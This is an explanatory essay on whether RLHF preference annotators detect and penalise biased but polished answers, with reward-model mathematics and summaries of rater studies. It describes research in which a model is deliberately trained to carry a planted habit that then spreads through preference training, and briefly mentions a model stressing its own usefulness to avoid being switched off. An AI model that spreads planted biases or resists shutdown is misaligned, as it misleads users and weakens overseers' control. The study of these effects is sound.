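# Can human annotators detect and penalise biased but high-quality answers in preference data?

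## What does a preference annotator do, and what would catching a biased answer require?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an ordinary question, but most people can read two answers and pick one. Preference annotators, also called raters or labellers, are paid to make these choices. The developer uses the choices to build a second model that scores answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

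An answer can win such a comparison on its merits and still be biased. Suppose a user writes that her money runs out before the end of every month and asks which budgeting app she should use. One answer thoroughly explains how to sort spending into categories, set a limit for each and handle irregular bills. At every step it also points her to Coinleaf, a fictional app, without giving a reason or mentioning any other app. The other answer is neutral but thin, saying in three sentences that several apps would do and that she might start with a free one. Most annotators would probably prefer the thorough answer, and training on that preference could teach the chatbot to promote Coinleaf.

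### From a choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a language model to answer questions instead of continuing text, then collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

In rough outline, the developer sends the budgeting question to the model more than once and gets different answers, because the model generates its words partly at random. An annotator reads the answers side by side and chooses one. Lambert reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the annotator held a conversation with the model, chose between two candidate replies, and could add notes or a general rating of the conversation. The scale for comparing replies had eight points, from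 a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with no middle point for a tie. Other interfaces allow ties.

The developer stores the result as a preference pair: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may have been wrong.

The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number, or score. The developer trains it to tend to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones, using a formula given in the next section. It can then score answers that no annotator has read. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling,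 the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. If annotators keep choosing answers that promote Coinleaf, all of these methods can lead to users seeing answers that promote it too.

Companies repeat this loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers keep updating the preference data and reward models in production training. Developers also prefer comparisons between answers from the current family of models, which Lambert considers important for good results. So a habit that one round strengthens will appear more often in the pairs that annotators see in the next.

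### People and machines as labellers

Much of this labelling no longer needs a person. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use human effort only where it matters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label a core set of pairs. For each further pair, the system retrieves similar human-labelled pairs and shows them as examples to a group of language models, which then vote. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a different division of work, in which a limited human budget goes to selected comparisons and AI labels cover the rest.

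Large companies still use human labels. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a training-data summary from Google (2026) both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. None of these documents gives proportions, and Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

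An annotator's oversights still matter when machines do some of the labelling. In an arrangement like Skywork's, if an annotator lets Coinleaf through, that label can become an example for later machine labels, so one lapse could count several times. AI judges also have their own biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, where "bias" has its statistical meaning of error that runs the same way each time.

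Ordinary users sometimes do similar work without pay or instructions. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the user picks the better of two responses. They presume that OpenAI trains a reward model on these choices. Lambert more carefully notes that some applications use such choices only to evaluate models.

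### Noticing, penalising and recording

An annotator can reject the thorough answer for favouring Coinleaf only if they notice the favouritism. This is harder than it sounds, because people expect a question about apps to be answered with a brand name. The sign of bias is that the answer doesn't compare Coinleaf with other apps, and an annotator who doesn't know the market may not notice the omission.

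An annotator who notices the bias must also mark the answer down for it. She may see that the answer pushes one brand but not penalise it, because the advice is otherwise sound or because her instructions ask about helpfulness and accuracy and don't mention brands. Lambert observes that some of the flaws in preference data lie outside the criteria developers think to give labellers. He also lists it as an open question whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values. The penalty is the amount by which a noticed bias lowers her valuation of the answer. When she chooses between two answers, the penalty changes the outcome only if it exceeds the quality gap, which is how much better the biased answer is than the other, apart from its favouritism.

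The annotator also needs a way to record her objection. In a forced choice, she can record only which answer she picked. Suppose three annotators pick the thorough answer in the budgeting pair. One misses the favouritism, another notices it but doesn't mind, and the third objects strongly but decides that three vague sentences would leave the user no better off. All three record the same label. Similarly, an annotator who picks the neutral answer because she dislikes long replies records the same label as one who rejects the thorough answer because it favours Coinleaf.

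Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, base their argument on this gap. A comparison shows which answer is better but not why, and a reward model trained on comparisons inherits the ambiguity. Their own human survey had the same limitation. They recruited 20 people through the crowdworking site Prolific, and each read 50 conversations with four candidate replies and marked the best and the worst. The criteria included avoiding "toxic, biased, or dangerous content" alongside helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. But the bias planted in this survey was needless repetition of the word "AI". Participants who noticed and disliked it could express that only through their choice of best and worst, which also reflected everything else they judged about the replies.

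Sometimes both answers have the same fault. If both promote Coinleaf equally hard, a labeller who objects to that cannot show it by choosing between them. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of RLHF on a model they had deliberately trained to combine the "AI" habit with good answers, using GPT-4.1 in place of human annotators. Pairs in which both answers had the habit grew from about 3% of the preference data to about 65%.

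A graded scale helps less than one might hope. An annotator could penalise the thorough answer for its treatment of Coinleaf by marking it as only slightly better, but the rating wouldn't show why. Anthropic's early work, like other projects Lambert describes, also reduced the eight-point scale to a binary signal before training the reward model. Written comments, which Lodoen and Orchard list among the established forms of feedback, can record the reason. An auditor can use them straight away, but they change the reward model only if the developer builds them into its training.

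A single vote for the neutral answer is weak evidence that an annotator caught the bias, because annotators often disagree even when no bias has been planted. Lodoen and Orchard cite agreement rates of 76% for the annotators OpenAI selected for an earlier GPT model and 63% in comparable work at Anthropic.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means a tilt towards a viewpoint, group, product or company that the question and the evidence do not warrant. Promotion is bias in favour of a product, a brand, or the model or its maker, as in the Coinleaf answer. Slant is bias in favour of one side of a political or social dispute. For example, a user might ask whether her city should cap rents, a question on which the evidence is divided. An answer that gives five developed arguments for a cap and one weak argument against it is slanted. Propaganda is text that uses persuasive techniques to advance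 a predetermined agenda. A propagandistic answer to the rent question might portray every opponent of the cap as a friend of slumlords, repeat a slogan and end with an appeal to join the campaign.

Slant and propaganda overlap, but slant can consist entirely of omission, with no loaded words for a reader to notice. The boundaries between categories also vary between studies. Hahm and colleagues list sexism, populism and militarism under propaganda, and Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike under promotion. They have a separate class for behaviour such as a model stressing its own usefulness to avoid being switched off. Some of this behaviour would count as promotion under the definition used here.

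An answer can be biased without containing a false statement. When Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write answers with a planted brand or cause, they told it to make everything after the opening sentence extremely accurate and safe, and to promote the brand or cause strongly there. An annotator could therefore check every sentence, find each one true, and still not know whether the answer is biased. By contrast, if the thorough answer said Coinleaf was free when the app costs eight dollars a month, an annotator could catch the error by looking at the price list. That error would also make Coinleaf look better, so an answer can be both inaccurate and biased.

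It is harder to tell a biased answer from a justified recommendation. Suppose the user had added that she shares a budget with a partner who earns in another currency. If Coinleaf is the only established app that handles two currencies, and the answer gives that as its reason, then recommending only Coinleaf is good advice. Whether such an answer is biased depends on the question and on what other apps offer, and an annotator can see only the question on the screen. Hahm and colleagues counted an answer as promotional if it named the brand. That rule is reasonable for a model they had trained to promote the brand, but on ordinary answers it would misclassify the two-currency recommendation as promotional.

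### Measuring detection, and why it is not the penalty

Because warranted and unwarranted brand mentions look alike, we need to know both an annotator's hit rate, which is the share of biased answers she flags, and her false alarm rate, which is the share of unbiased answers she flags. Suppose she reads 100 answers with unwarranted promotion and flags 60, then reads 100 without it and flags 10. Her hit rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is 10%. A colleague who flags every answer containing a brand name would have a hit rate of 100% and would look better on that measure alone, but he would also flag justified recommendations.

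The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the bias is. If 50 answers in 1,000 are promotional, the annotator who flags 60% of promotional answers and 10% of clean ones will flag 30 promotional answers and 95 clean ones. Only 24% of her flags are correct, so a developer who threw out every flagged answer would mostly throw out clean ones.

Whether annotators detect bias and whether they penalise it are thus different questions that need different evidence. To measure detection, a researcher has to know in advance which answers are biased and give annotators a way to flag them. One method is to mix seeded test pairs, which contain a known bias, into the annotators' normal work without telling them. To measure the penalty, the researcher needs choices or ratings, ideally on quality-matched pairs, in which both answers are equally good but only one is biased.

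Whether annotators penalise bias and whether they can detect it have to be tested separately. If they prefer the neutral answer in 80 of 100 quality-matched pairs, they are evidently penalising the bias, but they may not be able to say what put them off, and the preference may disappear when the neutral answer is also less substantial. A high hit rate on a flagging task doesn't show that they would penalise bias when choosing, because an instruction to look for bias may make people read more suspiciously than they do when they are only asked to pick the better answer. Few studies have tested either ability directly in people paid to label preference pairs. Much of the evidence comes from chatbot users, readers and other raters, who were seldom asked to choose between two answers for training.

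## How large must the penalty be before the reward model learns it?

Developers train a reward model on annotators' choices by assuming that every answer has a hidden score and that annotators usually choose the answer with the higher score. This assumption lets us calculate how much of an annotator's penalty for a biased answer the reward model learns. That amount depends mostly on how often annotators notice the bias, and much less on how strongly they object when they do.

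### From win rates to scores

The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward, the worth of answer A to the person judging. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) into the probability that A is preferred to B. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The gap is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred, so a gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn only the differences in worth between answers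 to a prompt from comparisons.

Nobody can observe r directly. The developer trains a reward model r_θ to approximate it, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model, by making this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ ln σ(r_θ(x, C) − r_θ(x, R))

C is the chosen answer, R is the rejected answer, and Σ sums over all the preference pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below.

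If annotators judge many pairs of the same kind and one type of answer wins 76% of the time, the loss is lowest when that type scores about 1.14 higher, because σ(1.14) is 0.76. So training pushes the score gap towards the log-odds of the win rate, whatever the annotators' reasons. Direct preference optimisation minimises the same loss, but replaces r_θ with a measure of how much more probable the chatbot now makes an answer than the original model did.

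### What missed bias does to the penalty

Now let one of the two answers be biased. Let g be the quality gap in log-odds, d the chance that an annotator notices the bias, and w the penalty, also in log-odds, that she applies when she notices. An annotator who misses the bias picks the biased answer with probability σ(g), and one who notices it does so with probability σ(g − w). Overall, the biased answer wins with probability

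(1 − d)σ(g) + dσ(g − w)

With a severe penalty of w = 3, an annotator who notices the bias in a quality-matched pair would reject the biased answer 95% of the time. If annotators notice it in only one case out of five (d = 0.2), the biased answer wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 4.7%, or about 41% of the time. The log-odds of 41% are −0.37, so the reward model learns a penalty of 0.37 instead of 3.

With a penalty that small, the thorough answer that promotes Coinleaf needs a quality advantage of only a little over 0.37 to outscore the neutral answer. If neither answer were biased, an answer with that advantage would win 59% of comparisons, so most people would call the two close. If the reward model had learned the full penalty of 3, the promotional answer would have needed an advantage large enough to win 95% of such comparisons.

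The table shows how the numbers change as the biased answer improves. The third and fourth columns give the detection rate at which the biased answer wins half the time. The last column gives the learned penalty, which is g minus the log-odds of the biased answer's actual win rate.

| Quality gap g | Wins if nobody notices | Break-even detection, w = 3 | Break-even detection if everyone who notices rejects it | Wins at d = 0.2, w = 3 | Learned penalty at d = 0.2, w = 3 |
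|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 73% | 38% | 32% | 61% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 43% | 76% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 48% | 86% | 1.17 |

For the biased answer to lose more often than it wins, annotators must notice the bias in about 38% of cases at g = 1 and about 62% at g = 2. Even if they always rejected the answer when they noticed the bias, they would still need to notice it 43% of the time at g = 2, because when they miss it they usually choose that answer for its higher quality.

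The same is true of the learned penalty. In quality-matched pairs with a detection rate of d = 0.2, raising w from 3 to infinity lifts the learned penalty only from 0.37 to 0.41. Doubling d to 0.4 lifts it to 0.76. A developer who wants reward models to penalise promotion therefore gains more from helping annotators detect it than from telling them to penalise it more heavily.

The learned penalty also grows with g, even when w and d stay fixed. At g = 2, the biased answer would lose only 12% of the time if nobody noticed the bias, and the few annotators who do notice double that to 24%. In a quality-matched pair, they raise its losses only from 50% to 59%, which is a smaller change in the odds. The biased answer's overall lead still rises with g, but no single deduction for bias fits every pair. A reward model that applies one will learn a compromise that depends on which quality gaps are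 common in the data.

Whether an annotator noticed the bias is "hidden context", a term Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take from earlier work for information about annotators that affects their choices but isn't in the dataset. A reward model that averages over hidden context can serve some groups badly. Here, the annotators who noticed the bias had better information than the others, but averaging gives their choices no extra weight.

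The formula assumes that every annotator applies the same penalty, that no one mistakes the neutral answer for a biased one, and that the chance of noticing the bias doesn't depend on quality. If a polished answer makes people less suspicious, d falls as g rises and the figures in the table are too optimistic.

### When the better answer is always the biased one

Often the reward model cannot tell quality and bias apart, although we have assumed so far that it can. Suppose the thorough answer in every pair is also the one that promotes Coinleaf, and a very simple reward model gives an answer α points for being thorough and β points for promoting Coinleaf. The score gap in every pair is then α + β.

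With g = 2 and d = 0.2, the promotional answer wins 76% of the time, and α + β must equal 1.14. A reward model with α = 2 and β = −0.86 penalises promotion, one with α = 1.14 and β = 0 ignores it, and one with α = 0 and β = 1.14 rewards it. All three give the required sum, so they have the same loss. A million more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't favour any of the three.

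Training may not end at the first solution. If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and finishes with 0.57 for each. The reward model would then reward promotion, although no annotator liked it and those who noticed it objected strongly. Large neural networks don't divide the credit so evenly, but the split could also be worse, because a brand name is easier to recognise than sound budgeting advice.

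Hahm and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind in their experiment with the repeated word "AI", where GPT-4.1 did the labelling. Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its labels gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. In the training data, the repeated word appeared only in the chosen answer in 41% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the word because the training pairs almost never compared equally good answers with and without it.

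Real preference data are seldom so lopsided, and researchers disagree about how much collecting more data would help when the two features only tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that perfectly correlated features cannot be disentangled, while strongly correlated ones require large amounts of data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, they study features that correlate with annotators' choices but do not affect quality. A model may come to rely on such a feature because it is more common in winning answers, or because it correlates with quality and the model attributes some of quality's effect to it. Both depend on the mix of pairs rather than their number, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the reliance.

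The two positions are compatible. The proof by Moya and colleagues uses a simplified model and holds "generically", which excludes the case where choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model captures quality exactly. In that case the two effects cancel, and enough varied data would separate quality from the unwanted feature. When annotators notice a bias only some of the time, their combined choices don't follow a single Bradley-Terry curve, so they fall outside that case.

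Moya and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model that chose between hotels. A formula rather than a person decided which hotel was better, based on price, distance and rating. During training, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby tended to go with the better hotel. The trained model picked the better hotel in 92% of new pairs of the same kind, but in only 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. An ordinary test on held-out pairs would have missed this fault. The earlier paper *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls the problem reward misidentification, meaning that a learned reward does well on test data but produces poor behaviour once a system optimises it.

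The remedy is to add pairs in which the two features don't vary together. Moya and colleagues added ties (pairs of equally good hotels that differed in the irrelevant details) and picked the winner of each at random. Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64% to 87%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), found that the most useful ties were those where the already trained model predicted the largest difference between the two answers. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy reached 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way, compared with 74.6% with 500 chosen at random.

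For Coinleaf, random labels on quality-matched pairs would push β towards zero. The reward model would stop rewarding promotion but wouldn't penalise it. A negative β requires pairs in which annotators notice the promotion and choose the neutral answer. Building quality-matched pairs also requires someone who can judge that two answers are equally good. A reply in the online discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about this research, accepts that ties cannot correct errors beyond the best judgement available to whoever builds them.

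Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that, under stated assumptions about how text arises, a method can recover the features that reflect real preferences even without a measure of the unwanted ones. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, which a developer would have little means of checking if promotion and quality always occurred together in the data.

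### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how many biased pairs it takes to shift a reward model. They studied formatting, which is easy to add to or remove from an answer without changing its content. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several answers to each prompt. They kept the 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in score and, for the baseline, deleted every sample that contained the format under study.

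They then added a small number of constructed pairs. In each, the chosen answer contained bold text or a list, and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the different mixtures. They tested the models on 200 pairs of answers per format that differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

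| Biased pairs added | Formatted version scores higher: bold | Formatted version scores higher: list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs could have such an effect because the baseline data contained no examples of the format. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about it, they all showed the same preference, and the two answers in each pair differed only in format. Annotators' lapses in ordinary work give a less concentrated signal, since two real answers differ in dozens of ways. In a mixture closer to ordinary data, where the biased answers were also better, Hahm and colleagues found that the bias began to spread when 5% of the pairs had a biased answer chosen over an unbiased one.

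If a few hundred carefully matched pairs can train a reward model to favour bold text, a similar number with the neutral answer chosen might train it to penalise unwarranted promotion. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and promotion takes more understanding to recognise than bold text does.

Reward models can pick up such preferences without anyone deliberately introducing them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and AI judges respond to five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. It reports that the models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. The rate of miscalibration, where models favour surface patterns over the substance people value, was above 50% for vagueness and jargon. Further training on pairs built to counter these features reduced average miscalibration by only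 6.9%.

People's choices are skewed in some of the same ways. In votes from ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a careful answer may also be better laid out, so the identification problem also arises in real human data.

Correcting one feature at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several unwanted features, each of which carries some information about quality. When a developer suppresses one, training favours the others more strongly. The paper predicts that correcting for length will mainly strengthen the preference for flattery and expressed confidence.

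### What selection does to a small tilt

A slight preference in the reward model can become a large one in the answers that users see, because the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers promote Coinleaf, and the developer uses best-of-N sampling with 16 answers to each prompt. If the reward model ranks every promotional answer above every neutral one, users see a neutral answer only when all 16 are neutral. This happens about 3% of the time (0.8^16), so users see a promotional answer about 97% of the time. If the scores are unrelated to promotion, the rate stays at 20%.

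Real reward models fall between these extremes. In the main experiment by Hahm and colleagues, best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers with the "AI" habit from 20% to 60%. They had trained that model to show the habit mostly when a prompt contained the words "can you". When they removed this condition, so that the habit went with good answers on all prompts, the share rose from 45.4% to 97.2%. When biased answers were only slightly better than the others, it rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. When quality was about equal, it didn't rise.

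So the rate can rise above 20% even when the reward model does not favour the bias. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four outside reward models, all of which scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The bias still spread, because this chatbot's biased answers were also its better ones, and the reward models gave better answers higher scores. A developer can prevent this only by making the penalty large enough to outweigh the difference in quality, or by getting the chatbot to write good answers without the bias.

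Training can also make the habit more common. Hahm and colleagues took a fresh Qwen3-4B model, in which the habit had no link to quality, and trained it against a reward model built on the biased pairs. The share of answers showing the habit rose from 10.0% to 21.4%. For a fresh Llama-3.2-3B model, it rose from 11.0% to 15.0%.

Training a chatbot in several rounds has a stronger effect than a single pass. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot that used bold text in 0.4% of its answers against a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists. One pass of direct preference optimisation raised that figure to 4.2%. When they split the same prompts into three rounds, and the chatbot wrote new answers for the reward model to rank in each round, the figure reached 26.9%. The reward model ranked the same number of answers in both cases, but in the later rounds those answers came from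 a chatbot that had already moved towards the planted preferences.

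## What happens when annotators judge strong answers with planted faults?

The reward model learns little from a penalty that annotators seldom apply, so it matters how often they catch a fault in an otherwise good answer. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault, or by checking answers carefully and comparing their findings with ordinary raters' verdicts. Most have studied factual errors, clumsy language or odd habits rather than promotion or slant, but their experiments still show how far an answer's length, fluency and confidence keep raters from catching or penalising its faults.

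### The closest test

The human survey by Hahm and colleagues comes closest to showing how preference annotators treat biased answers. As described earlier, participants picked the best and the worst of four replies, some of which needlessly repeated the word "AI". The researchers dropped 7 of the 1,000 conversations because the participant had picked the same reply as both best and worst. The other 993 divide as follows:

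| Best reply | Worst reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "AI" | Does not | 36.05% |
| Repeats "AI" | Repeats "AI" | 4.23% |
| Does not | Repeats "AI" | 1.31% |
| Does not | Does not | 58.41% |

In about 358 conversations only the best reply contained the repetition, and in 13 only the worst did. The instructions listed biased content as a fault, so participants who thought the repetition was biased could mark the reply down for it, but if any did, it rarely changed the outcome.

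In the survey, quality outweighed a harmless oddity, which doesn't show that annotators overlook propaganda. The planted bias was a superfluous word, which misleads nobody about anything important, and many people wouldn't consider it bias. The replies without the word were also much worse by design, so a participant who found the repetition irritating would still have been right to prefer a helpful reply with the word to a poor one without it.

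We also can't work out from these figures how many participants noticed the word. Among conversations where exactly one of the two picks had the habit, the one with the habit was the best reply 96.5% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3.3. If we treat this as an ordinary comparison between two answers, a quality gap of 3.3 with no penalty would produce that result, but so would a gap of 5 with every participant noticing the word and applying a penalty of 1.7. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask participants about the word or show them replies of equal quality.

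Hahm and colleagues ran the survey for another purpose, to check that the preference for biased replies didn't come from using GPT-4.1 as the labeller. The results support this, since GPT-4.1 agreed with the participants on the best reply in 54% of conversations and on the worst in 42%, compared with 25% for random picking.

In GPT-4.1's own labels, a modest advantage in quality easily outweighed a mild dislike of the habit. When replies with and without the habit were about equally good, only the rejected reply had it in 9.21% of pairs, and only the chosen reply had it in 5.74%. When the replies with the habit were slightly better, the figures were 0.66% and 22.56% respectively. Part of this swing arose because each pair consisted of the best and worst of four replies, which exaggerates small differences.

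### False statements in fluent answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to quality-matched pairs. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Six versions were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one version was correct and the other five each had a different fault: one minor factual error, about three minor ones, about three major ones, spelling mistakes, or grammatical mistakes. Where GPT-4 failed to include the fault, the researchers edited the answer by hand.

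They then recruited 377 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All had completed more than 5,000 earlier assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. Each worker saw a question with two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. To discourage careless clicking, the interface blocked submissions for the first 20 seconds. Twenty "experts" also judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. These were people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not professional fact-checkers.

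Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. They treated each version of the answer as a player with a starting rating of about 1000. A version that leads another by 100 points has an expected score of 64% against it, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
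| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, facts correct | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes, facts correct | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The correct answer leads the one with three major errors by only 66 points among crowd annotators, an expected score of 59%, and by 270 points among experts, an expected score of 83%. The major errors were not subtle. One sample GPT-4 answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice that combines yoga with playing the flute.

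Crowd workers gave more weight to length than to accuracy. By their ratings, a long answer with three major errors would score 58% against a short answer with none. By the experts' ratings, the short correct answer would score 69% against the long one. The crowd workers also rated false advice in good English about the same as sound advice in bad English, whereas the experts rated the sound advice much higher.

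The experts' figures are much less precise than the crowd's, because each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, compared with about 880 of the crowd's. Some of the crowd's indifference must be noise, since every gap in their ratings shrinks if some workers click more or less at random. But random clicking would shrink all the gaps alike, so it can't explain why length moved the crowd's ratings nearly twice as far as major errors did.

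The 66-point lead equals 0.38 in log-odds. The formula in the previous section gives almost the same figure for a quality-matched pair when one annotator in five notices a fault and applies a severe penalty of 3. But it would also give 0.38 if every annotator noticed the errors and penalised them only slightly. A second experiment by Wu and Aji, in which annotators judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, helps to decide between these explanations. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors a rating of 955, which is practically a tie. An annotator judging only accuracy has no reason to excuse a false statement in an otherwise useful answer, so most of these workers had probably missed the errors or hadn't read closely enough to find them.

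One of the planted errors looks much like promotion. The answer about stress recommended stress-relief seminars by Dr Monty Farquhar, whom GPT-4 had made up. Wu and Aji treated this as one factual error among several, so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone objected to the promotion.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider set of faults. It used thousands of evaluations from human and AI judges to test whether they overlook misinformation, show gender bias, defer to signs of authority or favour attractive presentation. Changes to the answers swayed both people and models, though to varying degrees. Only gender bias fits the definition of bias used here. Signs of authority and attractive presentation still matter because a biased answer can have both, and a rater who rewards them raises the answer's score without considering whether it is fair.

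### How one impression colours the others

People tend to let their general impression of something influence how they judge its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A teacher who likes a pupil's handwriting may also find the essay's argument more convincing. Similarly, an annotator impressed by an answer's thorough budgeting advice may assume the answer is also fair about which app to use.

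Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect while checking whether their raters were paying attention. The raters, native English speakers recruited through Prolific, rated answers in pairs. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models of 2023 or taken from human sources. In some pairs, the researchers replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt, and raters scored the replacement lower more than 97% of the time.

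A separate group of raters marked specific errors. They had instructions to judge each type of error separately, and to judge facts regardless of what the prompt had asked. A swapped answer is off topic, but it is no more likely than any other to be false or to contradict itself. The raters still marked swapped answers more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, but not for repetition, refusal to answer or bad formatting.

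Part of this may be because raters who compared a summary with the wrong article found that nothing matched and called the summary false, despite the instructions. That wouldn't explain why they also marked more self-contradiction, which depends only on the answer itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and let it guide their judgement of each error.

The faults that escaped the halo effect, such as refusals and repeated list items, are easy to see, while factual errors take time to find. Annotators' general impression of an answer may affect their ratings most when checking is laborious. If so, it would be likely to affect how they judge promotion and slant, because they would have to find out what the answer left out. However, the swapped answers show only that a bad impression spreads. For attractive but biased answers, we need evidence that a good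 impression does the same.

### What an overall score leaves out

This first experiment mainly tested which faults affect an overall score. One group of raters marked each answer for ten types of error, and another group gave it a score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers collected 4,440 annotations of 900 answers, including quality checks. They then used a regression to estimate how far the overall score falls when each error is present.

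Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Inconsistency here means misrepresenting something in the prompt, such as a claim made in an article the model was summarising. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of answers. Harmful content was one of the four, so the experiment can't show how much people would penalise it.

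Since the two groups were made up of different people, the data can't show whether those giving overall scores missed the factual errors or noticed them and gave them little weight.

Measurement error probably explains some of the difference too. Raters agreed closely about refusals, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and less closely about factual errors, at 0.64. Regressions underestimate the effect of a variable measured with a lot of random error, so the estimated effect of factual errors would probably have been larger if raters had marked them as reliably as refusals.

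The raters who marked errors also gave an overall score after going through the list. In almost every category, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Looking for faults seems to make people take them into account when scoring. Some raters may also have adjusted their scores to match what they had just ticked.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

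To test whether tone affects error detection, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions about how to write. One asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the subject, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no such instruction. The models were Llama 2 13B Chat, MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two versions of Command, all from 2023. The researchers didn't plant errors this time but relied on those the models made.

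Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors. They knew which types of error to look for, and the general instructions for this task included checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The rates below leave out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to researchers |
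|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

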